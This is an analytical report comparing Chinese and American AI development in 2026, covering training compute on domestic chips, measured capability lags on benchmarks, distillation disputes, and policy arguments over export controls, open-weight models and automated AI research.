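Chinese developers have used domestic chips mainly to run finished models. According to Blablová and Rahman, more than 90% of 130 notable Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 were trained on Western hardware. Apart from supply, the main obstacle to training on domestic chips is software. Most training code relies on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which Huawei's chips can't run. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is twelve years younger and has a reputation for crashes and poor documentation.

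VTC News, a Vietnamese outlet, relays estimates from the South China Morning Post of the time and money needed to switch to Ascend chips. A developer at a Shanghai research institute expected the switch to add at least 50% to his team's time and costs. According to an engineer in Beijing, training a well-known open design such as DeepSeek's would take two or three engineers an extra month, while a new design such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 would take about ten engineers more than six months. The salaries are trivial compared with the cost of chips, but Moonshot usually puts out a major release every six months, so the switch could set it back a full model generation.

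Meituan has made the strongest public claim for training on Chinese hardware. It said in June that it had trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese accelerators and that it also runs the model on them. It didn't name the supplier, and no independent check has been reported. The claim is plausible because Huawei had already trained models on several thousand of its own chips.

DeepSeek's next flagship, V5, would be a better test, because DeepSeek usually publishes enough to estimate a run's compute. The company has been training V5 on Ascend chips, according to unnamed people cited by the Wall Street Journal and earlier by The Information. But it may not complete the training, and some stages could still use Nvidia chips. Triolo calls 2027 critical for showing whether domestic systems can sustain long runs at close to Western performance.

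### What 50,000 chips could do in 90 days

Meituan's cluster provides a realistic size for a calculation. Suppose it consisted of Ascend 910Cs, each with a 16-bit peak of about 7.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds. At 30% utilization, the cluster could perform

50,000 × (7.5 × 10¹⁴) × 0.30 × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 8.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is 3.5 times the estimate for Doubao-pro, the largest Chinese run with a reasonably firm figure, and nine times the estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It is also more than twice the doubtful estimate for GLM-4-Plus. The result changes considerably under other assumptions.

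| 50,000 chips of this type | Peak speed (FLOP/s) | Utilization | FLOP in 90 days | Multiple of Doubao-pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | 3.8 × 10¹⁴ | 15% | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 0.9 |
| Ascend 910C | 7.5 × 10¹⁴ | 30% | 8.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 |
| Nvidia H100 | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ | 35% | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 5.4 |

The first row reflects the poor utilization that large clusters of Huawei chips have had in the past. Even at that utilization, the cluster could nearly match Doubao-pro's training compute in three months. So if Meituan's claim is true, domestic chips are no longer an obstacle to runs of the size that Chinese developers have carried out so far. But repeating Grok 4's training run in 90 days would take about 285,000 Ascend 910Cs at 30% utilization, nearly six times as many as Meituan reports.

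Meituan probably used far less than the cluster's full capacity for the final run. A rough estimate for LongCat-2.0, based on similar models, is 4 × 10²⁴ to 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The 50,000 910Cs could do that much computation in 4 to 13 days, or in 16 to 53 days at the slower rate in the table's first row.

National chip stocks predict the size of training runs even less well. The 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China could in theory perform 4.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days at 35% utilization, ten times as much as Grok 4's run. But even a developer that controlled them all couldn't easily combine them. A large run needs similar chips in one place with fast connections between them. H20s make up about an eighth of China's total, and the rest are of many types, spread over many sites. Huawei's connection system also had less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's in 2025, which leaves chips idle while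 data moves between them.

A developer with enough chips for a large training run also needs them for experiments and for serving customers. Over a full year, 50,000 Ascend 910Cs at 30% utilization could perform about 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If their owner used them only for research and put 12% of that compute into final runs, roughly Z.ai's share of spending, it would have about 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for all the models it released that year. It could train a larger model only by giving up experiments. Serving customers would leave even less for training, and DeepSeek may already be limiting its service to free up chips. Since mid-November it has limited the length of documents its chatbot will read, and people familiar with the company told the Wall Street Journal that it was moving chips to training.

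## Tested capability compared with training compute

In independent tests during 2026, the best Chinese models mostly performed about as well as American models had four to eight months earlier. That is a short lag for developers whose large training runs typically use 7 to 22 times less compute. It is short largely because, at the frontier's recent rate of progress, even a tenfold compute gap amounts to only about ten months. Distillation probably explains part of the rest, though benchmarks may also make the lag look shorter than it is.

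### How a capability lag is measured

A capability lag is the time since the leading models first reached a trailing model's current level. It doesn't measure how long the trailing developer will need to reach today's frontier, which is harder to estimate because it depends on that developer's future progress.

Measuring a lag requires one scale for old and new models, and no single benchmark provides it. New models get nearly full marks on easy tests, and old models get almost nothing on hard ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks using item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students and exam questions. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, describes the model behind it, which amounts to:

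expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A benchmark's difficulty is the capability a model needs to score 50% on it, and its slope is how sharply scores rise around that point. Epoch AI fits the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to match all the known scores as closely as possible. A model can therefore get an ECI score without being tested on every benchmark.

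The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a simpler version that treats each task as an exam question and gives all tasks the same slope. On its scale, a 400-point advantage means ten times the odds of solving a task. CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times higher. If V4-Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

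To calculate the lag on a given day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model and finds the last date when the leading American model scored no higher. It treats scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to about the end of 2025, every leading model was American, and the Chinese lag averaged seven months. The lag ranged from four to 14 months and was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4.

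Chinese models made almost no progress on the index in the last five months of 2025. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking scored 145.3 in July, and Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2 all scored between 144.6 and 145.3 later that year. Over the same months, the best American score rose from 147.4 to 154.0. By mid-December, no Chinese model had scored higher than OpenAI's o3, which was released eight months earlier.

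The lag at any one date is much less certain than the average. Qwen3-Max's confidence interval runs from 139.8 to 153.2. The model would be ahead of GPT-5.1 (November 2025) at the top of that range and behind o3-mini (January 2025) at the bottom.

### Lags measured in 2026

Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so comparisons of open and closed models roughly show how far Chinese models lag. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been four months, or 8 ECI points, behind the frontier on average since January 2026. It likens that 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out about eight months apart. The same gap in points can correspond to four months or eight because the frontier moves in jumps and companies other than OpenAI sometimes led it.

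CAISI's tests are useful because some of them are private, so developers can't have trained on the questions. DeepSeek reported that V4-Pro matched American models that were two months old, while CAISI found that it matched GPT-5, which was eight months old. Much of the disagreement comes from tests that DeepSeek hadn't reported. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, V4-Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a non-public set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, they scored 46% and 79%.

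CAISI is a US government body, so it isn't neutral, but it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a public science test to check that it was running the model properly.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates GLM-5.2, released in June, as about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

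Moonshot reported Kimi K3's results on 35 benchmarks in July. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot acknowledged in its launch post that K3 trailed both Sol and Fable 5 overall. The selection favoured K3's strengths, since 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested vision or agent tasks and none tested cybersecurity. Moonshot left out FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

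scaling01 calculated a preliminary ECI score of 155.5 for K3, with a 90% range of 153.9 to 158.2. This is between the scores of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, and implies a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Trend lines fitted to all the leading models give six months. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, the lag was only 1.2 to 1.6 months. That index uses fixed weights and gives 58% to agent tasks and short coding problems, which K3 is good at.

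Cybersecurity is the best-tested field. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found GLM-5.2 four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven on long simulated attacks. In 2025 the institute had measured lags of six to ten months. But GLM-5.2 matched only American models from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest advances the institute had seen.

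K3 did not catch up with those advances. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of exploit in any of the 41 tasks, while the best models did so in about 20. CAISI had given GLM-5.2 a score of 21% two weeks earlier, so small differences on this test mean little. By October the top open-weight model in this field was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which Epoch AI put six to seven months behind.

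| Source | Model | Tests | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese model, 2023–2025 | ECI | 7 on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Five fields | about 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall | about 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | about 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | Estimated ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis | 1.2 to 1.6 |
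| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 |

### Changes in the models and changes in the index

In July, K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index. By late November, the leading American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 and the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Artificial Analysis had also changed its method by adding tests on which Chinese models do slightly worse, including one that measures how often a model makes things up.

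The scores of 65 and 47 can be compared with each other, but the gap between them can't be compared with the July gap. Separating the effect of the new method from that of the new models would require scores for July's models under the November rules.

At least some of the widening is probably real, because it also shows up on the ECI. GPT-5.6 Sol, released a week before K3, scores 162, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, scores 166. K3's estimated deficit therefore grew from 6.5 points to 10.5 in two months.

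Adding models and benchmarks to the ECI can change the scores of older models. Epoch AI once described a 7-point gap as similar to the difference between o3 and GPT-5, but in its table from the end of 2025 those two models are only 3.2 points apart.

The lag also grows by a month every month until a better Chinese model comes out. American models reached K3's estimated level in February or March 2026, so K3 itself would be nine or ten months behind by early December. K3.1 Pro has presumably reduced that lag. Tom's Hardware estimates a lag of up to nine months, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half, based on dozens of tests. A lag of six to nine months seems most likely, though there is little evidence from after October.

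Press reports often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look much smaller. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 6% for June, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3% in October. Such figures depend heavily on the choice of tests. GLM-5.2 scored 4% lower than GPT-5.5 on GPQA Diamond, a science test on which both get over 90%, and 47% lower on PortBench. This may be one reason people keep describing China as catching up even though, as Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, evaluations over the past year have consistently found its models behind.

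### Converting a compute gap into months

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. Suppose the compute used for frontier models grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. The two together have the same effect as increasing compute 15-fold a year with unchanged methods. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good methods is then where the leader was when this combined quantity was a tenth as large:

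lag = 12 × ln(10) ÷ ln(5 × 3) ≈ 10 months

If distillation gives the follower the equivalent of three times as much compute, the effective gap shrinks from tenfold to 3.3-fold and the lag shrinks to about five months. The next table covers different gaps in training compute and different growth rates of frontier compute, assuming efficiency triples every year.

| Compute gap | Lag with fivefold compute growth | With a threefold gain from distillation | Lag with threefold compute growth | With a threefold gain from distillation |
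|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 times | 8.6 months | 3.8 months | 10.6 months | 4.6 months |
| 10 times | 10.2 months | 5.3 months | 12.6 months | 6.6 months |
| 22 times | 13.7 months | 8.8 months | 16.9 months | 10.9 months |

When compute at the frontier grows more slowly, the same gap in compute means a longer lag, because the leader took longer to cover that gap.

The ten-month lag assumes that efficiency grows threefold a year. Mertens and colleagues estimate that improvements in shared methods over about two and a half years were equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute, or roughly 2.3-fold a year. Using that rate raises the lag to 11 months.

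How quickly the follower learns new methods matters more. The calculation assumes it has them as soon as the leader does. If its methods are six months old, a tenfold compute gap means a lag of nearly 13 months. If it has only the methods the leader had when it first reached the same capability level, efficiency gains don't help it catch up at all, and the lag is 17 months.

The formula is unreliable for single pairs of models. Grok 4 took about 100 times as much compute to train as Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, which by the formula implies a lag of over 20 months. But the two came out 16 days apart in July 2025, and Grok 4 was only 2 points ahead on the ECI.

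The formula is more useful for working backwards from the measured lags. At 15-fold growth a year, a five-month lag corresponds to an effective gap of 3.1 times and an eight-month lag to 6.1 times. If the actual gap in training compute is tenfold, Chinese developers have made up for a factor of 1.6 to 3.2 by other means. If it is 22-fold, the factor is 3.6 to 7. Better methods or distillation could explain this, but so could errors in the compute estimates or tuning for benchmarks.

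### Independent innovation and copying

Chinese developers have found ways to use compute more efficiently. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released eight months after DeepSeek-R1, scores 5 ECI points higher, and Epoch AI estimates that it used slightly less training compute. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking also scores higher than gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model released within two weeks of it and trained with almost the same compute. But this comparison is weak evidence about the methods OpenAI keeps for its best models.

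The claim that Chinese developers innovate faster than American ones is harder to support. Epoch AI examined it in April 2026 and found some reasons to believe it. A shortage of compute pushes developers to save it, and a risky idea costs less to try in a small training run than in a large one. DeepSeek in particular has produced important new methods for attention and reinforcement learning.

But Epoch AI thinks the opposite is more likely. American developers have more compute for experiments, and some innovations, such as the Transformer design behind modern language models, save more compute in larger runs. OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living. OpenAI and Google also developed many of the most important advances, including reasoning models.

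Moonshot claims that K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient as K2, which came out a year earlier. Even if accurate, this is not evidence of faster innovation, because the whole field gains about that much in a year. Moonshot also used an estimated three to seven times as much compute for K3. Combined with the efficiency gain, that means effective compute grew roughly 8 to 18 times, compared with the 15-fold growth assumed for the frontier.

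The test scores fit this calculation fairly well. K3's estimated ECI score is 15 points higher than K2's, and the best American score rose by about the same amount between July 2025 and July 2026. Moonshot seems to have kept pace with the frontier by combining ordinary efficiency gains with a much larger training run.

Copying published ideas probably explains part of the short lag, because it gives followers the new methods that the formula assumes they have. It is less likely to take them further than the formula assumes, because leading developers copy too. Epoch AI has heard, only by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement of o1. Copies can also perform worse than the original. The academic team that tried to reproduce AlphaFold 2 used about half as much compute but scored 80% on a test of protein structures, compared with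 90% for AlphaFold 2.

### How much distillation can save

In the clearest public example of distillation, DeepSeek used outputs from its own R1 model to train several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models. Epoch AI compared the results on two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, and on the science test GPQA.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
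| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Epoch AI found that distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA and by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH. The smallest distilled model scored 86% as high as R1 on MATH but less than half as high on the other two tests.

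The training itself was very cheap. Epoch AI puts the data at about 4 billion tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the usual formula gives

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP

DeepSeek's additional training to turn V3 into R1 took nearly 800 times as much compute as the Qwen model's distillation. But the Qwen model first needed its own pre-training, which probably took about as much compute as V3's. If so, distillation replaced compute-intensive post-training but hardly reduced total compute.

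Savings across a wide range of abilities are harder to measure. Olmo 3, a fully open American model, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth as many training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving in that case. Fewer tokens don't necessarily mean an equal saving in compute when the data come from another model.

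Distillation has other limits. Small models can't store all the knowledge in a large one, and the leading developers can withhold their strongest models from the public. Models usually also need a lot of their own reinforcement learning to reason well in many settings.

Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation narrows a compute gap several-fold but probably doesn't make up for a tenfold one, even combined with innovation and copying. This agrees with the lags measured in 2026. A tenfold gap and a threefold gain from distillation give a lag of five months, close to scaling01's estimate for K3. However, a sevenfold gap and a twofold gain would give the same lag, so the agreement doesn't confirm either the tenfold gap or the threefold gain.

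### The dispute over distillation

Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs without permission. Epoch AI calculates that MiniMax could have collected about 100 billion tokens, assuming at least 10 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each. That is 25 times as much as DeepSeek needed for its Qwen models, and enough to improve a model's post-training considerably.

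Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese developers reject the claim that distillation produced their large advances. This doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's accusation, since a developer could have trained on Claude's outputs and still owe most of its progress to its own work. Anthropic can see how customers use its service, but not what they later do with the answers or how much the answers improve a model.

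Evidence from the models' writing is no more conclusive. Some analysts identify words and phrases that a model uses unusually often and compare them with those of other models. Their results suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI outputs to outputs from Google's Gemini. But Epoch AI has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models may have been trained on data from DeepSeek's models.

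Distillation might also explain why K3 is weaker at cybersecurity than in other fields, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests. The public versions of American models have safeguards against cybersecurity work, so their outputs would contain less of it to learn from. GLM-5.2 doesn't fit this explanation, because CAISI found it closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than overall.

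In October, Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation. If the Chinese lag grows over the next year, that could suggest distillation had been important. But the November limits on remote access could also increase the lag.

### What benchmarks miss

A developer that tunes its models for well-known benchmarks can look closer to the frontier than it is. V4-Pro's weaker results on private tests are consistent with this, though DeepSeek may instead have reported the tests its model did best on. Benchmarks may be especially likely to overstate the capability of distilled models. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's small models, which it takes to be distilled from larger ones, often do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge.

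Average scores also understate differences in reliability on long tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most capable models that UK AISI and CAISI had tested earlier finished it six and seven times.

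The evidence on long tasks is still mixed. UK AISI considers its simulated networks weaker evidence than its short tasks because it has fewer networks. In Moonshot's own tests, K3 scored 42 on SWE Marathon, a test of long programming projects, ahead of Sol at 39 and Fable 5 at 35. Moonshot nevertheless acknowledges a "noticeable gap in user experience" compared with those two models.

Release dates are an imperfect guide to when a developer reached a given level of capability. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch. scaling01 thinks more thorough safety testing by American companies could make the true lag about a month longer than the gap between release dates. Chinese developers also have unreleased models, so release dates misstate the lag only by the difference between the American and Chinese delays.

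The backward-looking lag also doesn't measure how far the leaders have advanced since they passed the follower's level. Including Mythos Preview, which has an estimated ECI score of 161, doesn't change K3's lag. On scaling01's trend lines, Chinese models would reach that score in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview came out. That delay is about twice K3's backward-looking lag.

Finally, a test score doesn't show how much compute a developer needs to serve its users. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reports a test in which seven models each built an online coffee shop, and most of the sites worked perfectly. The task cost $11.91 with K3 and $48.99 with Fable 5, but only $4.35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. These prices also reflect profit margins or discounts, so they are a poor measure of the computation involved.

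For routine work, a cheaper model may be good enough. The American start-up Polsia cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by switching most of its work to a MiniMax model, though its founder said he would use Anthropic's models if cost didn't matter. For large-scale use, the number of chips also matters. If two countries had equally good models of the same size, the one with ten times as much compute for serving users could run about ten times as many copies.

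## Arguments about what the trend means for competition between states

On present evidence, the most capable models will probably remain American for at least the next two or three years. Analysts disagree about how much that matters. Chinese developers give away models that trail the frontier by less than a year and that are good enough for many users. But a small lead could grow quickly if AI systems begin to do much of the research that produces their successors.

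### Tighter controls and a longer American lead

The fullest case for tighter controls is Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published in May, six months before the US restricted remote access to chips. Anthropic argues that compute is the most important input into a frontier model and that American and allied companies control most of the supply. It says Chinese developers have talented researchers, but thinks they have stayed close to American developers by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models. Anthropic says that if the US government closed these routes, it "may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead". It expects AI to transform economies and militaries by 2028, so it thinks decisions made in 2026 will determine who leads then.

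Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter limits would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. With the same growth rates as before (fivefold a year for frontier compute, threefold for algorithmic efficiency) and no gain from distillation, that implies a lead of

12 × ln(11) ÷ ln(5 × 3) ≈ 10.6 months

That is slightly below Anthropic's range. A 50-fold gap would give a lead of about 17 months. This is conceivable because Anthropic also cites an analysis in which Huawei's output falls to 2% of Nvidia's in 2027, but China's existing chips will remain useful for years. A 24-month lead would take a 225-fold gap. A 25-fold gap would produce that lead only if no new American methods reached China for two years, which is hard to imagine while researchers publish papers and change employers. A lead of about a year therefore looks achievable with good enforcement,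 but two years looks optimistic.

The record so far also gives some reason to doubt Anthropic's forecast. The US tightened its controls in 2023, yet the Chinese lag averaged seven months from 2023 to 2025 and didn't clearly grow. Anthropic blames the loopholes and may be right, but then its forecast is about a policy that nobody had tried. The November rule on remote access is the first real test of part of that policy.

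Some critics expect a shortage of compute to make Chinese developers more inventive. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, notes that new architectures and post-training methods improved models in 2025 without making them larger. Chinese developers helped make some of these methods standard. Anthropic answers that finding better algorithms also takes compute, because researchers have to run experiments. Epoch AI agrees on that point and thinks the compute gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. It is much less sure about later years, when Chinese chip production could catch up.

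Anthropic competes with the companies it wants to restrict, so it has a commercial interest in the policy. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that American frontier developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Anthropic hopes for a longer lead in 2028, of at least 12 months.

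### Cheap open-weight models

Luong mainly worries that the United States could keep its lead in training and still lose ground, because China benefits from wide use of its models. The argument rests on two feedback loops. In the first, Chinese developers publish a model's weights, thousands of outsiders adapt it, and developers build on the results. In the second, factories, warehouses and robots that use these models generate data unavailable on the internet, which companies use to improve the next version.

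Small, specialised models connect the two loops. A model that inspects products on an assembly line needs few chips, and a firm can adapt an existing open-weight model in days. Controls on advanced chips are meant to limit frontier training and hardly affect this kind of work.

The evidence for the first loop is fairly good. In August 2025, Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Late that year, seven of the ten most downloaded models were Chinese, and outsiders had uploaded more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen. Price explains part of this. In January 2026, Kimi K2.5 cost a quarter as much to use as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and scored the same on Artificial Analysis's index. By August, Chinese developers were increasingly winning customers worldwide on price, according to Semafor's *China closes the gap in AI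 race with US* (2026), though the best American models were still more capable.

Downloads are a weak measure of competition, however. The most downloaded model in late 2025 was a small ByteDance video-captioning model, which takes few customers from OpenAI. Luong also cites a venture capitalist's rough estimate that 80% of US start-ups build on Chinese models, but this is very unlikely to be true of start-ups in general, since so many use closed American models. Anthropic says businesses adopt Chinese open-weight models less than closed frontier ones. Chinese models are popular on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many developers' models, but Epoch AI points out that most Claude users don't go through it.

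There is less evidence for the second loop. Luong's example is a factory in Guangdong where AI inspection cut equipment repair rates by 20% and saved about $140,000 a year. The example doesn't show that the factory's data made any model better elsewhere. Luong also lists obstacles. Chinese law restricts the sharing of personal data, censors keep deleting web pages, and Z.ai's Tang Jie has called the country's high-quality data "fragmented and scattered".

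Whoever runs an open-weight model supplies the hardware, which is a major advantage for a country short of chips. When Airbnb uses Qwen for customer service on servers outside China, it uses none of China's compute. But if Airbnb runs the model itself, Alibaba may earn nothing from it to fund its next training run. Both Anthropic and Epoch AI see signs that Chinese developers are keeping more of their best models closed. If that continues, the developers will earn more from each user but will need chips to serve them, and Luong's first loop will weaken.

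A lead of several months hardly matters for customer service or factory inspection. It matters more in cybersecurity, because the first side to get a new capability can repair its software or attack someone else's before the other side catches up. Firefox's developers, who had early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic itself accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster, so the two arguments conflict less than they appear to.

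### Military use

To use AI in its armed forces, a country needs access to a capable model, not the ability to train one. Anthropic says the Chinese military already buys DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and to support cyberattacks. Controls on training chips can only delay or weaken later models, not take away the ones it already has.

The ability to train matters for capabilities that only frontier models have. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese developer had reached the level of Mythos Preview first, the Chinese government could have used that model to break into American infrastructure before anyone else had a comparable one. Anthropic adds that a government could deploy such capabilities within weeks. That is plausible for cyberattacks, which are software, but less so for weapons, which armies have to test and combine with other equipment.

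Some military risks depend little on who has more compute. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, says the Chinese military wants AI to help it decide and act faster than its adversaries. He worries that commanders under pressure will come to rely on a machine's recommendations. This could happen as easily with a model a year behind the frontier as with the best one.

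### Independence in chips

Another argument is that export controls slow China for a few years but speed up its independence from US chips. On this view, cutting off the better US chips protects Huawei from competition, which brings it the orders it needs to expand and gives Chinese developers a reason to rewrite their software for its chips.

China's recent behaviour fits this. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s while China tried to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

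Anthropic replies that China was seeking independence anyway. Beijing launched its Made in China 2025 plan and its national chip fund years before the controls. Anthropic also quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying American chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the idea that imports would slow self-sufficiency.

China's block on H200 imports is evidence for both sides. It suggests that the Chinese government, unlike that executive, agrees with opponents of the controls that imports would hold back domestic chipmakers. But those opponents often conclude that the US should sell China more chips to keep it dependent, which can't work if China refuses to buy them.

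The argument is also weaker when the US restricts chipmaking machines as well as chips. Extra orders encourage Huawei to expand, but they don't give SMIC better lithography machines or improve CXMT's memory yields. Controls on chips alone would probably help Chinese chipmakers more, relative to the harm they cause.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about when the most important AI systems will arrive, which can't be determined from compute estimates. If they arrive by 2028, Chinese chip production will still be far behind and the export controls will have served their purpose. But the United States may have given up a lasting source of influence for a temporary lead if they don't arrive until the late 2030s.

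### Automated AI research

So far, a fairly stable compute gap has coincided with a fairly stable capability lag. That relationship could change once AI systems do much of the work of AI research. The side with more chips could run more copies of its best model as researchers, discover better methods sooner and use them to train a better model. Epoch AI calls this a wildcard that could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stays fixed.

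Suppose AI doubles the pace of efficiency gains at American developers, so that efficiency grows ninefold a year instead of threefold. If Chinese developers stay at threefold and compute grows fivefold a year on both sides, the gap in effective compute (compute multiplied by efficiency) triples every year.

| | Effective gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.1 times | 5 months |
| After one year | 9.3 times | 7 months |
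| After two years | 28 times | 10.5 months |

The lag grows slowly because the leaders now make more progress each month. A seven-month lag would look much like today's, even though the effective gap would have tripled. If automated research does cause a divergence, comparisons of release dates will therefore understate it.

American developers have reported signs of such a speed-up. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its systems, according to Freedom Bunker, and a Google executive said in September that the company was seeing early signs of AI improving itself. The share of code is a poor measure of research speed, since researchers may spend most of their time waiting for experiments. In April, Epoch AI guessed that the gains were "maybe noticeable but not game-changing" and expected that to change within a few years. Amodei says AI can't yet build its successor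 without people but may be able to soon.

A speed-up in American research wouldn't by itself widen the gap with China, because Chinese developers use AI in their research too. Anthropic complains that they use American models to do so. If a model that is six months old is nearly as good a research assistant as the newest one, both sides will speed up by similar amounts. Ten times as many automated researchers won't make discoveries ten times as fast, since many would duplicate one another's work. Automated researchers would also need chips for their experiments, which favours the side with more compute.

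The measured lag seems to have grown between July and November 2026, as it would if the two countries were diverging, but China's compute shortage and better American defences against distillation could also explain that. The feedback may already be speeding up American research, but nobody has shown that it is widening the gap between the United States and China.

### Choices for other states

Most countries can't train a frontier model, but they can choose how to get access to a good one. Their options differ mainly in who can withdraw that access.

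| Choice | What the country gets | Who can withdraw it | Ability to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use American models or rent American chips | The best models, or computing power for its own developers | The supplier or the US government | Only with rented chips |
| Adopt Chinese open-weight models | Slightly older models that it can run and modify | Nobody, once it has downloaded them | Adaptation only |
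| Pool money with other countries | A shared cluster and jointly owned models | The partners | Yes, probably below the frontier |

The Trump administration promotes exports of American AI, and Anthropic supports this partly because it would keep Chinese companies from establishing themselves in foreign markets. A country that adopts American AI gets the most capable systems but depends on American export policy, which has changed several times since 2022.

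China offers an alternative, particularly for developing countries. In July, President Xi Jinping urged governments to use open-source AI and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". He later proposed an open-source community and a shared cloud platform for BRICS, a group of large developing economies, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

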